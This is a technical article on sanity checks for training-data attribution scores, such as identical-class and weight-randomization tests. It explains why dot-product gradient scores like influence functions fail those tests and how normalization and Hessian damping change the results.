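# Sanity checks for training-data attribution: same-class and weight-randomization tests

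## What do these tests ask of an attribution score?

Training-data attribution traces a model's output back to the examples the model learned from. An attribution method takes a trained model, one test input and the training set, and gives each training example a score. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) defines such a method as a function that returns these scores as a vector, in which each entry represents one example's contribution to the output. People use the scores to find mislabelled images behind a wrong prediction, or to justify a prediction to a user by showing the training example that mattered most.

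A bad attribution score is hard to spot because every method returns a ranking with some training example at the top. Researchers therefore run a few tests that take little compute before they trust a score. In the identical-class test, a score passes on a given test input if the top-scored training example has the class that the model predicted for that input. For the identical-subclass test, the researcher randomly merges the classes into two broad ones, trains a model on those, and checks whether the top example shares the test input's original class, which the new labels hide. The weight-randomization test compares the scores from the trained model with the scores from a randomly initialized copy. If the two rankings of the training set agree, the score does not depend on what the model learned.

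The weight-randomization test comes from research on image explanations. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. They compared each map with one from an untrained network of the same architecture and, separately, with one from a network trained on shuffled labels. Some widely used methods produced much the same map regardless of these changes. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020, published at ICLR 2021), Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues applied weight randomization to rankings of training examples, dropped the shuffled-label test, and added the two class tests. Their models were small even for the time, with at most 2.2 million parameters.

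### Why not simply retrain?

The question behind most attribution scores is a counterfactual one. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, put it as what would happen to a prediction if a given training point were absent. Write z for the test input with its label, z′ for a training example, ℓ for the loss, θ for the weights after training on everything and θ₋ for the weights after training on everything except z′. The leave-one-out effect is then

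τ(z, z′) = ℓ(z; θ₋) − ℓ(z; θ).

A positive value means that the loss on the test input rises when z′ is missing, so z′ helped.

In principle, anyone can check a score against this number by deleting the example and training again, but this takes many training runs. The leave-one-out check in *LoRIF* (2026) covered 50 of 1,024 training sequences on GPT2-small, a tiny language model by current standards, and took 2,550 runs. Each of 50 random seeds required one run on the full set and one run per deleted example. The same check on all 1,024 sequences would take more than 51,000 runs.

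The 50 seeds are there because training is random. Initial weights and batch order differ between runs, so the same dataset yields different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a training run as one draw from a distribution over models, and an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. Comparing one run with the example to one run without it would mix the example's effect with random variation between runs.

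Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how much randomness in training obscures the leave-one-out effect. They used datasets small enough to retrain the model without each example in turn. They trained a two-layer convolutional network from ten initializations, kept the last five checkpoints of each run, and ran a t-test on whether the effect differed from zero. The average p-value was 0.331 on 150 handwritten digits and 0.692 on 500 photos from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, so for a typical pair of training and test examples the effect could not be distinguished from noise. Initialization was the main source of the noise. When the starting weights were fixed and only the batches were reshuffled, the average p-value for the digits fell to 0.025. Some pairs showed a stable effect in most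 of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for those.

Deleting many examples at once produces a larger effect, but training randomness can still obscure it. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, retrained models on random subsets of the data and measured the ratio of the variance due to training randomness to the variance due to the choice of subset. For the median test input, this ratio was 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, and 0.19 and 0.39 for two language tasks. By their formula, a perfect attribution method would show a correlation of only about 0.48 with CIFAR-10 models retrained once per subset, and about 0.77 with averages over five retrainings. Their paper offers a correction that reduces the number of runs needed but still requires some.

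*MAGIC* (2025) points out that standard attribution methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, which may not be a good description of the particular deployed model someone wants to explain.

The low-compute tests avoid all of this because none of them involves retraining with examples left out. *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?*, from the documentation of quanda, a software framework for evaluating attribution methods, divides evaluations into three groups: comparison with retraining, usefulness in a practical task such as finding mislabelled data, and heuristics or sanity checks. It lists weight randomization as a heuristic. It lists predicting the model's decision from its attributions, which is closely related to the identical-class test, as a practical task.

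### The scores

Hanawa and colleagues ran the tests on fourteen scores. Each takes a test pair z = (x, y) and a training pair z′ = (x′, y′), where y is the class the model predicts for x, even if that prediction is wrong.

Nine of the fourteen scores measure how similar two inputs are. They turn each input into a vector φ and compare the vectors by distance, cosine or dot product. The vector is the raw input, the activations of the last hidden layer, or the concatenated activations of all hidden layers. The raw-input versions don't use the model, and Hanawa and colleagues included them as naive baselines. None of the nine scores uses the training label.

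The other five use the gradient g, which lists how fast the loss on one example changes with each weight. g depends on the label because the loss does. In the table, H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. F is the Fisher information matrix, the average outer product of the gradient of the model's log-probability with itself, with labels drawn from the model's predictions.

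| Score | Formula | Depends on the training label |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | −‖φ − φ′‖² | no |
| Cosine | cos(φ, φ′) | no |
| Dot product | ⟨φ, φ′⟩ | no |
| Grad-Dot | ⟨g, g′⟩ | yes |
| Grad-Cos | cos(g, g′) | yes |
| Influence function | ⟨g, H⁻¹g′⟩ | yes |
| Relative influence | cos(H^(−1/2) g, H^(−1/2) g′) | yes |
| Fisher kernel | ⟨g, F⁻¹g′⟩ | yes |

In 2019, Guillaume Charpiat and colleagues interpreted Grad-Dot in terms of a small training step. One more step on z′ with step size η changes the weights by −ηg′ and, to first order, changes the loss on the test input z by −η⟨g, g′⟩. A high Grad-Dot score therefore means that a little more training on z′ would lower the loss on z. Grad-Cos divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so it depends only on the angle between them.

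The influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect itself. Suppose training has minimized the average loss, and z′ then gets a small extra weight ε in that average. The total gradient is zero at the new minimum too, and differentiating it with respect to ε gives H·(dθ/dε) + g′ = 0. The model's weights therefore move at the rate −H⁻¹g′ and, by the chain rule, the test loss changes at the rate −⟨g, H⁻¹g′⟩. Removing z′ from a set of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n, which raises the test loss by about ⟨g, H⁻¹g′⟩/n. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign because they define influence as the effect of adding weight to an example. Hanawa and colleagues drop it so that a high score marks a helpful example. Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian as expressing how strongly the rest of the training data resist the change, so z′ has more influence when its gradient points in a direction that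 hardly affects the other examples' losses.

This derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and a model at its minimum, and neither condition holds for deep networks. The Hessian of a real network can have negative eigenvalues, so implementations add a damping term or substitute the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation without negative eigenvalues, as Zhu and Cangelosi explain. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) summarizes work by Juhan Bae and colleagues, who found that influence functions as computed in practice can track a quantity other than leave-one-out retraining. The derivation therefore doesn't establish that the score is right. The formula is also slow to compute, and Hanawa and colleagues skipped the influence function and the Fisher kernel on their largest network because the matrix inverse took too long.

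*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) proposed relative influence after finding that plain influence functions kept returning the same few outliers. Across 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the five most influential training examples per image included only 4,869 distinct examples, and the model gave those examples' labels an average probability of just 0.511. Relative influence instead looks for the training example with the largest effect on the test loss for a fixed overall change in the model's predictions. The score is the influence of z′ on z divided by the square root of the influence of z′ on itself. For a given test input, this gives the same ranking as the cosine in the table, except that *RelatIF* uses the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian. With relative influence, the number of distinct examples rose to about 26,430.

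The Fisher kernel comes from pattern recognition. *Deep Fishing* (2015) credits it to Jaakkola and Haussler, who used it to measure the similarity of two samples under a probabilistic model. Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels*, used it to find the training examples most responsible for a set of predictions. Barshan and colleagues note that under maximum-likelihood training the influence function takes exactly the form of a Fisher kernel, so any gap between the two in practice comes from departures from that ideal.

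Multiplying g by H^(−1/2) or F^(−1/2) turns the influence function and the Fisher kernel into dot products as well, so every score in the table except the distances is either a dot product or a cosine of two vectors. Unlike a cosine, a dot product grows with the length of the training example's vector, which matters for the class tests.

### The residual and the features

In a softmax classifier with a linear last layer, the gradient scores for that layer break down into parts that a person can interpret. The layer takes features h as input and has a weight vector wₖ for each class k. The class score is sₖ = ⟨wₖ, h⟩, and softmax turns the class scores into probabilities pₖ. The loss is −log p for the labelled class.

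Differentiating the loss with respect to sₖ gives pₖ − 1 for the labelled class and pₖ for every other class. These numbers together form the residual r: the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector of the label, which has a one at the label and zeros elsewhere. The derivative of sₖ with respect to wₖ is h, so the gradient of the loss with respect to wₖ is rₖh. To get Grad-Dot over this layer, multiply the gradients of the two examples and add up over the classes:

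⟨g, g′⟩ = Σₖ rₖ r′ₖ ⟨h, h′⟩ = ⟨r, r′⟩ · ⟨h, h′⟩.

Dividing by the gradients' lengths gives cos(r, r′) · cos(h, h′) for Grad-Cos. Hanawa and colleagues derive both results for logistic regression, where h is the raw input and the factorization covers the whole model. In a deep network, the factorization is exact only for the last layer. The lower layers add terms to Grad-Dot that do not factor as cleanly, but these also depend on the residual, because backpropagation starts from it.

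The feature term measures how similarly the network represents the two inputs. The residual term depends on the labels and on how badly the model fits each example. A residual is never positive at the example's own label and never negative anywhere else, so two examples with the same label always have ⟨r, r′⟩ ≥ 0. If the labels differ, the product can have either sign. In a made-up example with the classes cat, dog and ship, the model gives a test image the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It predicts cat, so the test residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

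| Training example | Predicted probabilities | Residual | Dot product with test residual | Cosine with test residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, well fitted | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.98 |
| Cat, badly fitted | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | −0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Dog, badly fitted | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, −0.70, 0.10 | −0.31 | −0.89 |

If the features matched equally well, Grad-Dot would score the badly fitted cat almost ten times as high as the well-fitted one, while Grad-Cos would score them nearly the same. Both would rank the dog last. Koh and Liang had found the same structure in the influence function for two-class logistic regression, which multiplies a sign that depends on whether the labels match, a factor for how wrong the model is on each example, and a product of the inputs with H⁻¹ in between. They concluded that outliers can dominate the model's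 parameters because they have high loss.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for a property if nothing can have the property without meeting the condition. It is sufficient if meeting it guarantees the property. Having four sides is necessary for being a square but not sufficient, because other rectangles also have four sides.

Hanawa and colleagues present all three tests as necessary conditions, or "minimal requirements". They advise against using a score that fails any of them to explain predictions by similar examples. The reasoning follows Adebayo and colleagues' work on saliency maps. Any explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that leave its output the same. If one of these is incompatible with a task, the method is unsuitable for that task. For example, an explanation that stays the same after someone scrambles the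 network's weights cannot help to debug that network. But passing a test rules out only one invariance, so a method that passes may still be useless. A score that compared only labels would always pass the identical-class test.

All of this assumes that the condition really is necessary, and that depends on what the score is for.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its prediction, and plausible if it convinces the person reading it. It can be either one without the other. Adebayo and colleagues compared an ordinary edge detector with several saliency methods and found its output strikingly similar to some of theirs. The edge detector's output is plausible but not faithful, because it doesn't depend on the model or its training data. The outliers that influence functions return may be faithful but not plausible. Barshan and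 colleagues consider them a poor explanation for an end user but concede that someone debugging the model may want exactly those examples.

Hanawa and colleagues designed the class tests for plausibility. They argue that a user who is told "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" will think the model has made an error and stop relying on it, even when the prediction is correct. They cite psychological work by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) on algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. That work concerns reactions to wrong answers, not to odd justifications for right ones, so it supports the argument only by analogy. The claim still seems likely enough when the similar image comes from the wrong class. It is shakier when only the subclass is wrong, since many people would accept a frog as a reason for calling a cat an animal.

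However, a score does not have to pass the class tests to measure influence accurately. The leave-one-out definition does not require the most helpful training example to share the predicted class. Koh and Liang found that, in a model that distinguished ones from sevens, many of the training images harmful to a test seven were themselves sevens. Training examples with the same label can therefore help or hurt a prediction, and a score that measured these effects accurately could fail a class test as a result.

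The weight-randomization test is meant to check whether a score is faithful to the model, and the case for requiring a score to pass it is much stronger than for the same-class test. If a score ranks the training examples the same way for a trained network and an untrained one, it contains no information about what the network learned, whatever the purpose of the explanation.

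## Which scores pick a top example from the wrong class, and why?

A score's pass rate on the identical-class test is the share of test inputs for which the top-scored training example has the class that the model predicts. The test ignores the input's true class because the top example has to explain the model's decision, even a wrong one. If the model classifies a photo of a cat as a dog, a training image of a dog passes and one of a cat fails. Researchers can therefore run the test on an inaccurate model. Grad-Cos had a pass rate of 1.00 on one classifier that Hanawa and colleagues trained, although the classifier got only 35% of its test images right.

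One of their examples is a headline about a California poll that showed John Kerry widening his lead. The model correctly classified it as World news. The influence function returned a Sports headline about the death of a Greek judo athlete, and the Fisher kernel returned a Business item about Linux. Grad-Cos passed with a World headline about another Kerry poll. Grad-Dot also passed, with a World headline about the adjournment of a trial unrelated to the election, because the test only checks whether the labels match.

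A pass rate also needs a chance level for comparison. For C classes of equal size, *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) puts the chance level at 1/C, the expected pass rate of a score that ranks the training examples at random. A score that returned the same training example for every input would also get 1/C, since it would pass exactly when the input's predicted class matched that example's class.

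Hanawa and colleagues also define a top-k version, which requires all k highest-scored examples to have the predicted class. They argue that users can be more confident in a prediction if several examples support it. They report results for k = 10, which is much stricter than checking only the top example. With ten equal classes, random picks would pass for about one in ten billion inputs.

### The experiment

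Hanawa and colleagues ran the tests on two image datasets, two text datasets and two datasets of tables.

| Dataset | What the model classifies | Classes | Training examples | Models (number of weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 5,500 | Convolutional network (12,000), logistic regression (8,000) |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photos of objects | 10 | 5,000 | MobileNetV2 (2.2 million), convolutional network (12,000), logistic regression (31,000) |
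| TREC | Questions, by category | 6 | 2,726 | Bi-LSTM (20,000), logistic regression (7,000) |
| AGNews | News items, by topic | 4 | 6,000 | Bi-LSTM (27,000), logistic regression (9,000) |
| Vehicle | Vehicle types, from 18 features | 4 | 423 | MLP (1,000), logistic regression (76) |
| Segment | Image regions such as sky or window, from 19 features | 7 | 924 | MLP (1,000), logistic regression (140) |

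MobileNetV2 is a compact image network. A Bi-LSTM is a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, and an MLP is a small stack of fully connected layers. Logistic regression has no hidden layers.

For each of these 13 settings, Hanawa and colleagues trained a model on a random subset of the data, sampled 500 test inputs, scored all the training examples for each input and recorded the pass rate. They repeated this ten times, so each score was tested 5,000 times per setting. They trained the CIFAR-10 models on the whole training set before training them on the 5,000 sampled images, because accuracy dropped sharply without the first stage. Images outside the sample therefore also influenced those models.

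| Score | Settings | Average pass rate, top example | Average pass rate, all of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Cos | 13 | 0.996 | 0.96 |
| Last-layer cosine | 7 | 0.888 | 0.64 |
| Relative influence | 12 | 0.779 | 0.52 |
| Grad-Dot | 13 | 0.701 | 0.45 |
| Influence function | 12 | 0.372 | 0.04 |
| Fisher kernel | 12 | 0.226 | 0.02 |

The last column is the unweighted average of their results for the individual settings. With equal class sizes, random picks would average about 0.17 on the top example, so the Fisher kernel was not far above chance. The number of settings differs because the three scores that use a matrix inverse are missing for MobileNetV2, and last-layer scores exist only for the seven neural networks. Grad-Cos averages 0.99 on those seven networks, so its lead over the last-layer cosine is not due to the easier settings.

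The influence function averaged 0.372, but its results varied widely. On neural networks it was mostly at chance, with 0.09 on MNIST and 0.10 on CIFAR-10 (ten classes each), 0.24 on AGNews (four classes) and 0.15 on Segment (seven classes). On logistic regression it did better for text and tables, with 0.86 on TREC and 0.78 on Vehicle, but it scored only 0.09 on CIFAR-10. The distance between raw pixels, which doesn't involve the model, passed on 93% of the same MNIST inputs for which the influence function passed on 9%.

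Last-layer cosine does reasonably well without using any training labels. Its pass rate was within 0.11 of the model's accuracy on all seven networks. This makes sense because if the network represents a test input as a dog, the nearest training images are ones it also represents as dogs, and some of those will have another label if the network makes mistakes. On the small CIFAR-10 network, last-layer cosine passed on 78% of inputs, and all ten of its top examples had the right class on 33%. If the ten picks were independent, the second figure would be about 8%. The failures therefore cluster, with some test inputs having neighbours that nearly all share the predicted class and others lying in mixed regions.

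### Long vectors

Hanawa and colleagues traced the low pass rates of Grad-Dot, the influence function and the Fisher kernel to the length of the training examples' vectors. Each score is a dot product ⟨φ, φ′⟩ of a test vector φ and a training vector φ′, where φ is the gradient g for Grad-Dot, H^(−1/2)g for the influence function and F^(−1/2)g for the Fisher kernel. This dot product equals ‖φ‖ · ‖φ′‖ · cos(φ, φ′). The test vector's length ‖φ‖ is the same for every training example, so the ranking depends on the training vector's length ‖φ′‖ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

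Suppose i is a training example that a good score should return, and j is one from the wrong class. Then j is certain to outrank i if

‖φᵢ‖ < ‖φⱼ‖ · cos(φ, φⱼ).

Multiplying both sides by ‖φ‖ turns the right side into the score of j and the left side into ‖φ‖ · ‖φᵢ‖, which is the highest score i could get, since a cosine is never above 1. So when the inequality holds, i scores lower than j even if it points in the same direction as the test input. An example with a cosine of 0.1 outscores every example less than a tenth as long.

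In a made-up two-dimensional case, the test vector is (1, 0), a training example of the same class is at (1, 0.1), and one of another class is at (2, 20).

| | Same class, (1, 0.1) | Other class, (2, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.005 | 20.1 |
| Dot product with the test vector | 1 | 2 |
| Cosine with the test vector | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| Negative squared distance to the test vector | −0.01 | −401 |

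The dot product ranks the other-class example first, even though that example's vector is almost at a right angle to the test vector. Cosine similarity and distance both rank the same-class example first.

Real gradients easily differ in length by this much. For the last layer, the length of the gradient is the length of the residual times the length of the features. In a two-class problem, an example whose label has a predicted probability of 0.99 has the residual (−0.01, 0.01), and one whose label has a probability of 0.1 has the residual (−0.9, 0.9). With equally long features, the badly fitted example's gradient is 90 times as long, so it gets the higher dot-product score whenever its cosine with the test gradient exceeds about 0.011, even if the well-fitted example's cosine is 1. In a network with thousands of weights, many unrelated pairs of gradients would exceed that threshold by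 chance.

A training image with a different label can also get a high score. The test image with the residual (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) is predicted to be a cat rather than a dog or a ship. If the model gives a training image labeled ship the probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, that image's residual is (0.05, 0.9, −0.95). The dot product of the two residuals is 0.07, compared with 0.045 for a well-fitted cat. The ship's score is positive because the model puts too much probability on "dog" for both images, and it is high because the model's error on the ship is so large. The cosine of the residuals ranks the cat higher, at 0.98 compared with 0.14 for the ship.

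If large errors on a few examples are the cause, Grad-Dot should do worst when the model fits all but a few examples. The results of Hanawa and colleagues fit this quite well. In the seven settings where the model's accuracy was 0.81 or lower, Grad-Dot's pass rate was at least 0.71, and it was 1.00 for the least accurate model, logistic regression on CIFAR-10, which had an accuracy of 0.35. In five of the six settings with higher accuracy, the pass rate was 0.55 or lower, including 0.30 for the MNIST network, which had an accuracy of 0.98. The exception was logistic regression on MNIST, with an accuracy of 0.92 and a pass rate of 0.87. The comparison is rough because these accuracies are on test data, and the fit on the training data is what should matter.

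Dot products of activations have the same weakness. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the dot product of last-layer activations passed on 20% of inputs and their cosine on 78%. On the Segment network the gap was larger, 17% against 97%. But sensitivity to vector length doesn't always lower the pass rate. On MobileNetV2 both scores had a pass rate of 100%, and on the two text datasets the dot product was slightly ahead of the cosine.

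### The same examples for many inputs

A training example with a very long vector ranks high for every test input with which it has even a slightly positive cosine. A large share of inputs meet that condition, so a few long vectors pointing in different directions can rank first for almost every input. Hanawa and colleagues found this pattern on the small CIFAR-10 network. Few training images had very long vectors, but the influence function, the Fisher kernel and Grad-Dot selected only those images. They selected the same images repeatedly, whatever the class of the test input, and the cosine seemed to have hardly any effect on the choice.

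This also explains how the influence function can score exactly at chance without being random. If the same few images rank at the top for every test input, it passes whenever the predicted class matches the class of the top-ranked image, which is about one time in ten for ten balanced classes. The top-10 test also fits this explanation, since the influence function passed it on 0% of MNIST and CIFAR-10 inputs, after rounding.

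Barshan and colleagues, who proposed relative influence to avoid such outliers, distinguish global from local influence. An example with a long gradient has global influence because changing its weight during training shifts the whole model and therefore many predictions. Someone who wants to know why the model made a particular prediction is asking about local influence, so showing them the same outlier for every prediction doesn't answer their question.

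### Dividing out the length

The obvious fix is to replace the dot product with a cosine or a distance. A cosine removes the effect of length. A distance penalizes length, because −‖φ − φ′‖² contains the term −‖φ′‖², which grows with the square of the length, while its dot-product term grows only linearly. Hanawa and colleagues tried both on the three gradient scores. The cosine version of Grad-Dot is called Grad-Cos, and that of the influence function is called relative influence. The table gives their pass rates on the top example for seven of the settings.

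| Setting | Influence function | Relative influence | Fisher kernel | Fisher kernel, cosine | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, logistic regression | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
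| AGNews, Bi-LSTM | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Vehicle, logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Segment, MLP | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.97 |

The Fisher kernel gains the most, with its average over all twelve settings rising from 0.226 to about 0.96, which moves it from last place to second. The distance versions also help, but less. On the Segment MLP, the distance between gradients passed the top-10 test on 43% of inputs, compared with 84% for Grad-Cos. Distance probably does worse because a well-predicted test input has a gradient close to zero, as do most well-fitted training examples of every class, so these gradients are all close to each other whatever their direction.

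The repair works so well that length must be the main cause of the failures in most settings, but it barely helps the influence function on CIFAR-10.

### Where normalization does not help

On CIFAR-10, relative influence passed the same-class test on 12% of inputs for the small convolutional network and 13% for logistic regression, where chance is 10%. The distance version reached 14% on both. Relative influence is a cosine between vectors H^(−1/2) g, which ignores their lengths, so its failures must come from their directions.

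The logistic regression is the more informative of the two models because it rules out two common explanations for the failure. Its loss is convex, so the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, and gradient length was not a problem because Grad-Dot already had a pass rate of 1.00, even on the top-10 test. Adding the inverse Hessian made the score pick the right class only about as often as chance.

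The Fisher kernel's results on the same model show that this is not inherent in the formula. For an input x with one-hot label e and predicted probabilities p, the derivative of the loss with respect to the class scores is the residual p − e. The second derivative is diag(p) − ppᵀ, which does not depend on the label because e is a constant. The Hessian H is the average over the training set of the Kronecker product of this matrix with xxᵀ. The Fisher matrix F has the same form, but in place of the second derivative it uses the average outer product of the residual with itself, taken over labels drawn from the model's own probabilities. That average is the covariance matrix of a one-hot label, which is also diag(p) − ppᵀ, so H and F are the same matrix for logistic regression.

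So the influence function and the Fisher kernel should give identical scores on every logistic regression in the experiment, but they don't. On CIFAR-10, the cosine version of the influence function passed on 13% of inputs and that of the Fisher kernel on 99%. On Vehicle, where the model has only 76 weights and an exact calculation is easy, the unnormalized versions had pass rates of 0.78 and 0.26, respectively. The gap must come from how Hanawa and colleagues computed the matrices or their inverses. They could have used different amounts of damping, an iterative approximation of the inverse, or a Fisher matrix built from the training labels instead of labels sampled from the model. The averages of 0.372 and 0.226 are therefore results for two implementations, and other implementations of the same formulas could give very different results.

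Damping alone can make a large difference. The Hessian H of a logistic regression always has directions with no curvature, because adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes none of the probabilities. On Vehicle, 19 of the 76 dimensions have no curvature. H therefore has no inverse, and implementations invert H + λI instead, where λ is the damping. In a direction with curvature κ, this inverse multiplies the gradient by 1/(κ + λ), so a small λ greatly amplifies the gradient in the directions with the least curvature.

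In a made-up example with two directions, the first has a curvature of 10 and the second has a curvature of 0.001. The test gradient is (1, 0.02). A same-class training example has the gradient (1, −0.02), and a training example from another class has (−1, 0.05).

| Damping λ | Relative influence, same class | Relative influence, other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | −0.79 |
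| Very large (equal to Grad-Cos) | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The second coordinate is tiny in all three gradients, but without damping it decides the ranking, and the top example comes from the wrong class. With a little damping, the top example comes from the right class. Photos probably have many directions like this. Neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, so the differences between them vary little across the training set and have low curvature in a logistic regression on raw pixels. An inverse Hessian with little damping would magnify these differences, which carry little information about the class.

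When λ is much larger than every curvature, as in the bottom row of the table, H + λI is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, so relative influence is nearly the same as Grad-Cos. Increasing the damping can therefore raise the pass rate of relative influence, but past some point the rate depends little on the Hessian. The pass rate of any Hessian-based score is hard to interpret without the value of λ.

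On larger networks, approximating the inverse adds further error. The usual method computes only the product of H⁻¹ with a vector v, without forming H⁻¹ itself. It starts from a guess u and repeats the update u ← u + α(v − Hu), where α is a small step size, until v − Hu is close to zero. After k steps, a direction with curvature κ has the weight (1 − (1 − ακ)ᵏ)/κ in place of 1/κ. For very small κ this is about αk, so stopping early has much the same effect as damping, but with a strength that nobody has chosen deliberately. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, call these products difficult to approximate efficiently. Their algorithm, ASTRA, runs the same kind of iteration with a preconditioner, a rough inverse that takes little compute and rescales each step.

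Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, are more sceptical about using the inverse Hessian to weight a network's parameters. They point out that practical methods replace the Hessian with a proxy, that the theory assumes a fully converged model while researchers compute gradients at checkpoints that are not at a minimum, and that randomly projecting the gradients to fewer dimensions loses information. They conclude that the weighting comes from an inexact and noisy signal, and propose learning a weight for each group of parameters from data. Only the first problem clearly applies to the small logistic regressions in the class test, which converge easily and need no projection, but it is enough to explain what went wrong there.

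### What a normalized score measures

Normalization changes what the score measures. Grad-Dot measures the effect of one training step on z′ with a fixed step size, so the length of g′ belongs in the score because a longer gradient moves the weights further. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, give a variant in which the step is just large enough to lower the loss on the training example z′ by a fixed amount ε. The weights then change by −εg′/‖g′‖², and the loss on the test input falls by ε⟨g, g′⟩/‖g′‖². Grad-Cos lies between the two. If every training example moves the weights by the same distance, the loss on the test input falls in proportion to ⟨g, g′⟩/‖g′‖, which gives the same ranking as Grad-Cos for one test input.

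| What is the same for every training example | Training gradient's length enters as | (1, 0.1), same class | (2, 20), other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | ⟨g, g′⟩ | 1 | 2 |
| Distance the weights move | ⟨g, g′⟩ / ‖g′‖ | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| Fall in the loss on the training example | ⟨g, g′⟩ / ‖g′‖² | 0.99 | 0.005 |

The last two columns use the vectors from the earlier example. Any of the three quantities could be the right one for some purpose, but ordinary gradient descent holds only the step size fixed. An example can therefore get a high Grad-Cos score even when the model's loss on it is already almost zero. Its gradient points in the right direction, but another training step on it would have almost no effect. The example may have mattered early in training, when its gradient was longer, but that can't be determined from gradients at the final weights.

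Normalization has nevertheless become a common choice. Bacha and George used Grad-Cos in their method, which marks the regions of a training image that influenced a prediction. They chose Grad-Cos partly because it avoids the Hessian and partly because it did best on the three tests of Hanawa and colleagues. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18, a standard image network several times larger than anything in the original experiment.

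Some methods for language models also compare gradients by cosine, but for reasons unrelated to classes, since their training examples are texts without class labels. One is LESS, a 2024 method that selects data for fine-tuning a language model to follow instructions. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains its use of cosine as a guard against long answers, which could otherwise dominate the ranking through the size of their gradients. *Influcoder* (2026) follows LESS, explicitly to avoid over-weighting examples with large gradients, and leaves out the inverse Hessian because its estimate can be unstable.

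The field hasn't settled on one form of the gradient. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares raw gradients, gradients scaled to length one, and gradients adjusted as in the Adam optimizer, which rescales each weight's update by the size of its past gradients. It treats the influence function's H⁻¹g as another option. Li and colleagues note that TrackStar, a 2024 method for large language models, combines normalized gradients with an approximate Hessian. This makes it similar to relative influence. *Influence Functions & Preconditioners*, a documentation page for the attribution software Bergson, lists damping among the usual hyperparameters and describes scaling gradients to unit length as a heuristic that people sometimes apply. "Heuristic" is a fair label because the leave-one-out derivation doesn't include that step.

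## Can a score pass the class test by reading the label?

Grad-Cos can pass the identical-class test on a network that has learned nothing, because a training example's gradient depends on its label. A representation score does not use the label, so it can pass only if inputs of the same class lie close together.

### How the label enters the gradient

Suppose the model gives a training image the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for cat, dog and ship. If the image's label is cat, its residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). If the label changes to dog but the image and weights stay the same, the residual becomes (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) and the features don't change. For a test image with the residual (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the residual term of Grad-Dot drops from 0.14 to −0.36.

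Two residuals with the same label have matching signs in every place, so their dot product is never negative. For different labels y and y′, let p(k) be the probability of class k for the test input and p′(k) the probability for the training example. Then

⟨r, r′⟩ = −(1 − p(y)) p′(y) − p(y′)(1 − p′(y′)) + Σ p(k) p′(k), summed over all k except y and y′.

When two examples have different labels, two terms lower their residual product. The product can be positive only if the model puts enough probability on some third class for both inputs, so with two classes it is never positive.

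Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023) did much the same calculation in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* to explain why influence scores are unstable. They are a different team from Nguyen, Seo and Oh, who measured the noise in retraining. They also computed Grad-Dot scores for the language model BERT on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Pairs of reviews with the same label almost always had a positive score. Scores for pairs with different labels formed a sharp peak around zero and were about equally likely to be positive or negative. With two classes, the positive half of that peak can't come from the residuals, so it must come from reviews whose features have a negative dot product, or from the lower layers if the scores included them. For a classifier with a single linear layer, *On Influence Functions, Classification Influence, Relative Influence,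 Memorization and Generalization* (2023) has a theorem connecting the sign of the influence to the label.

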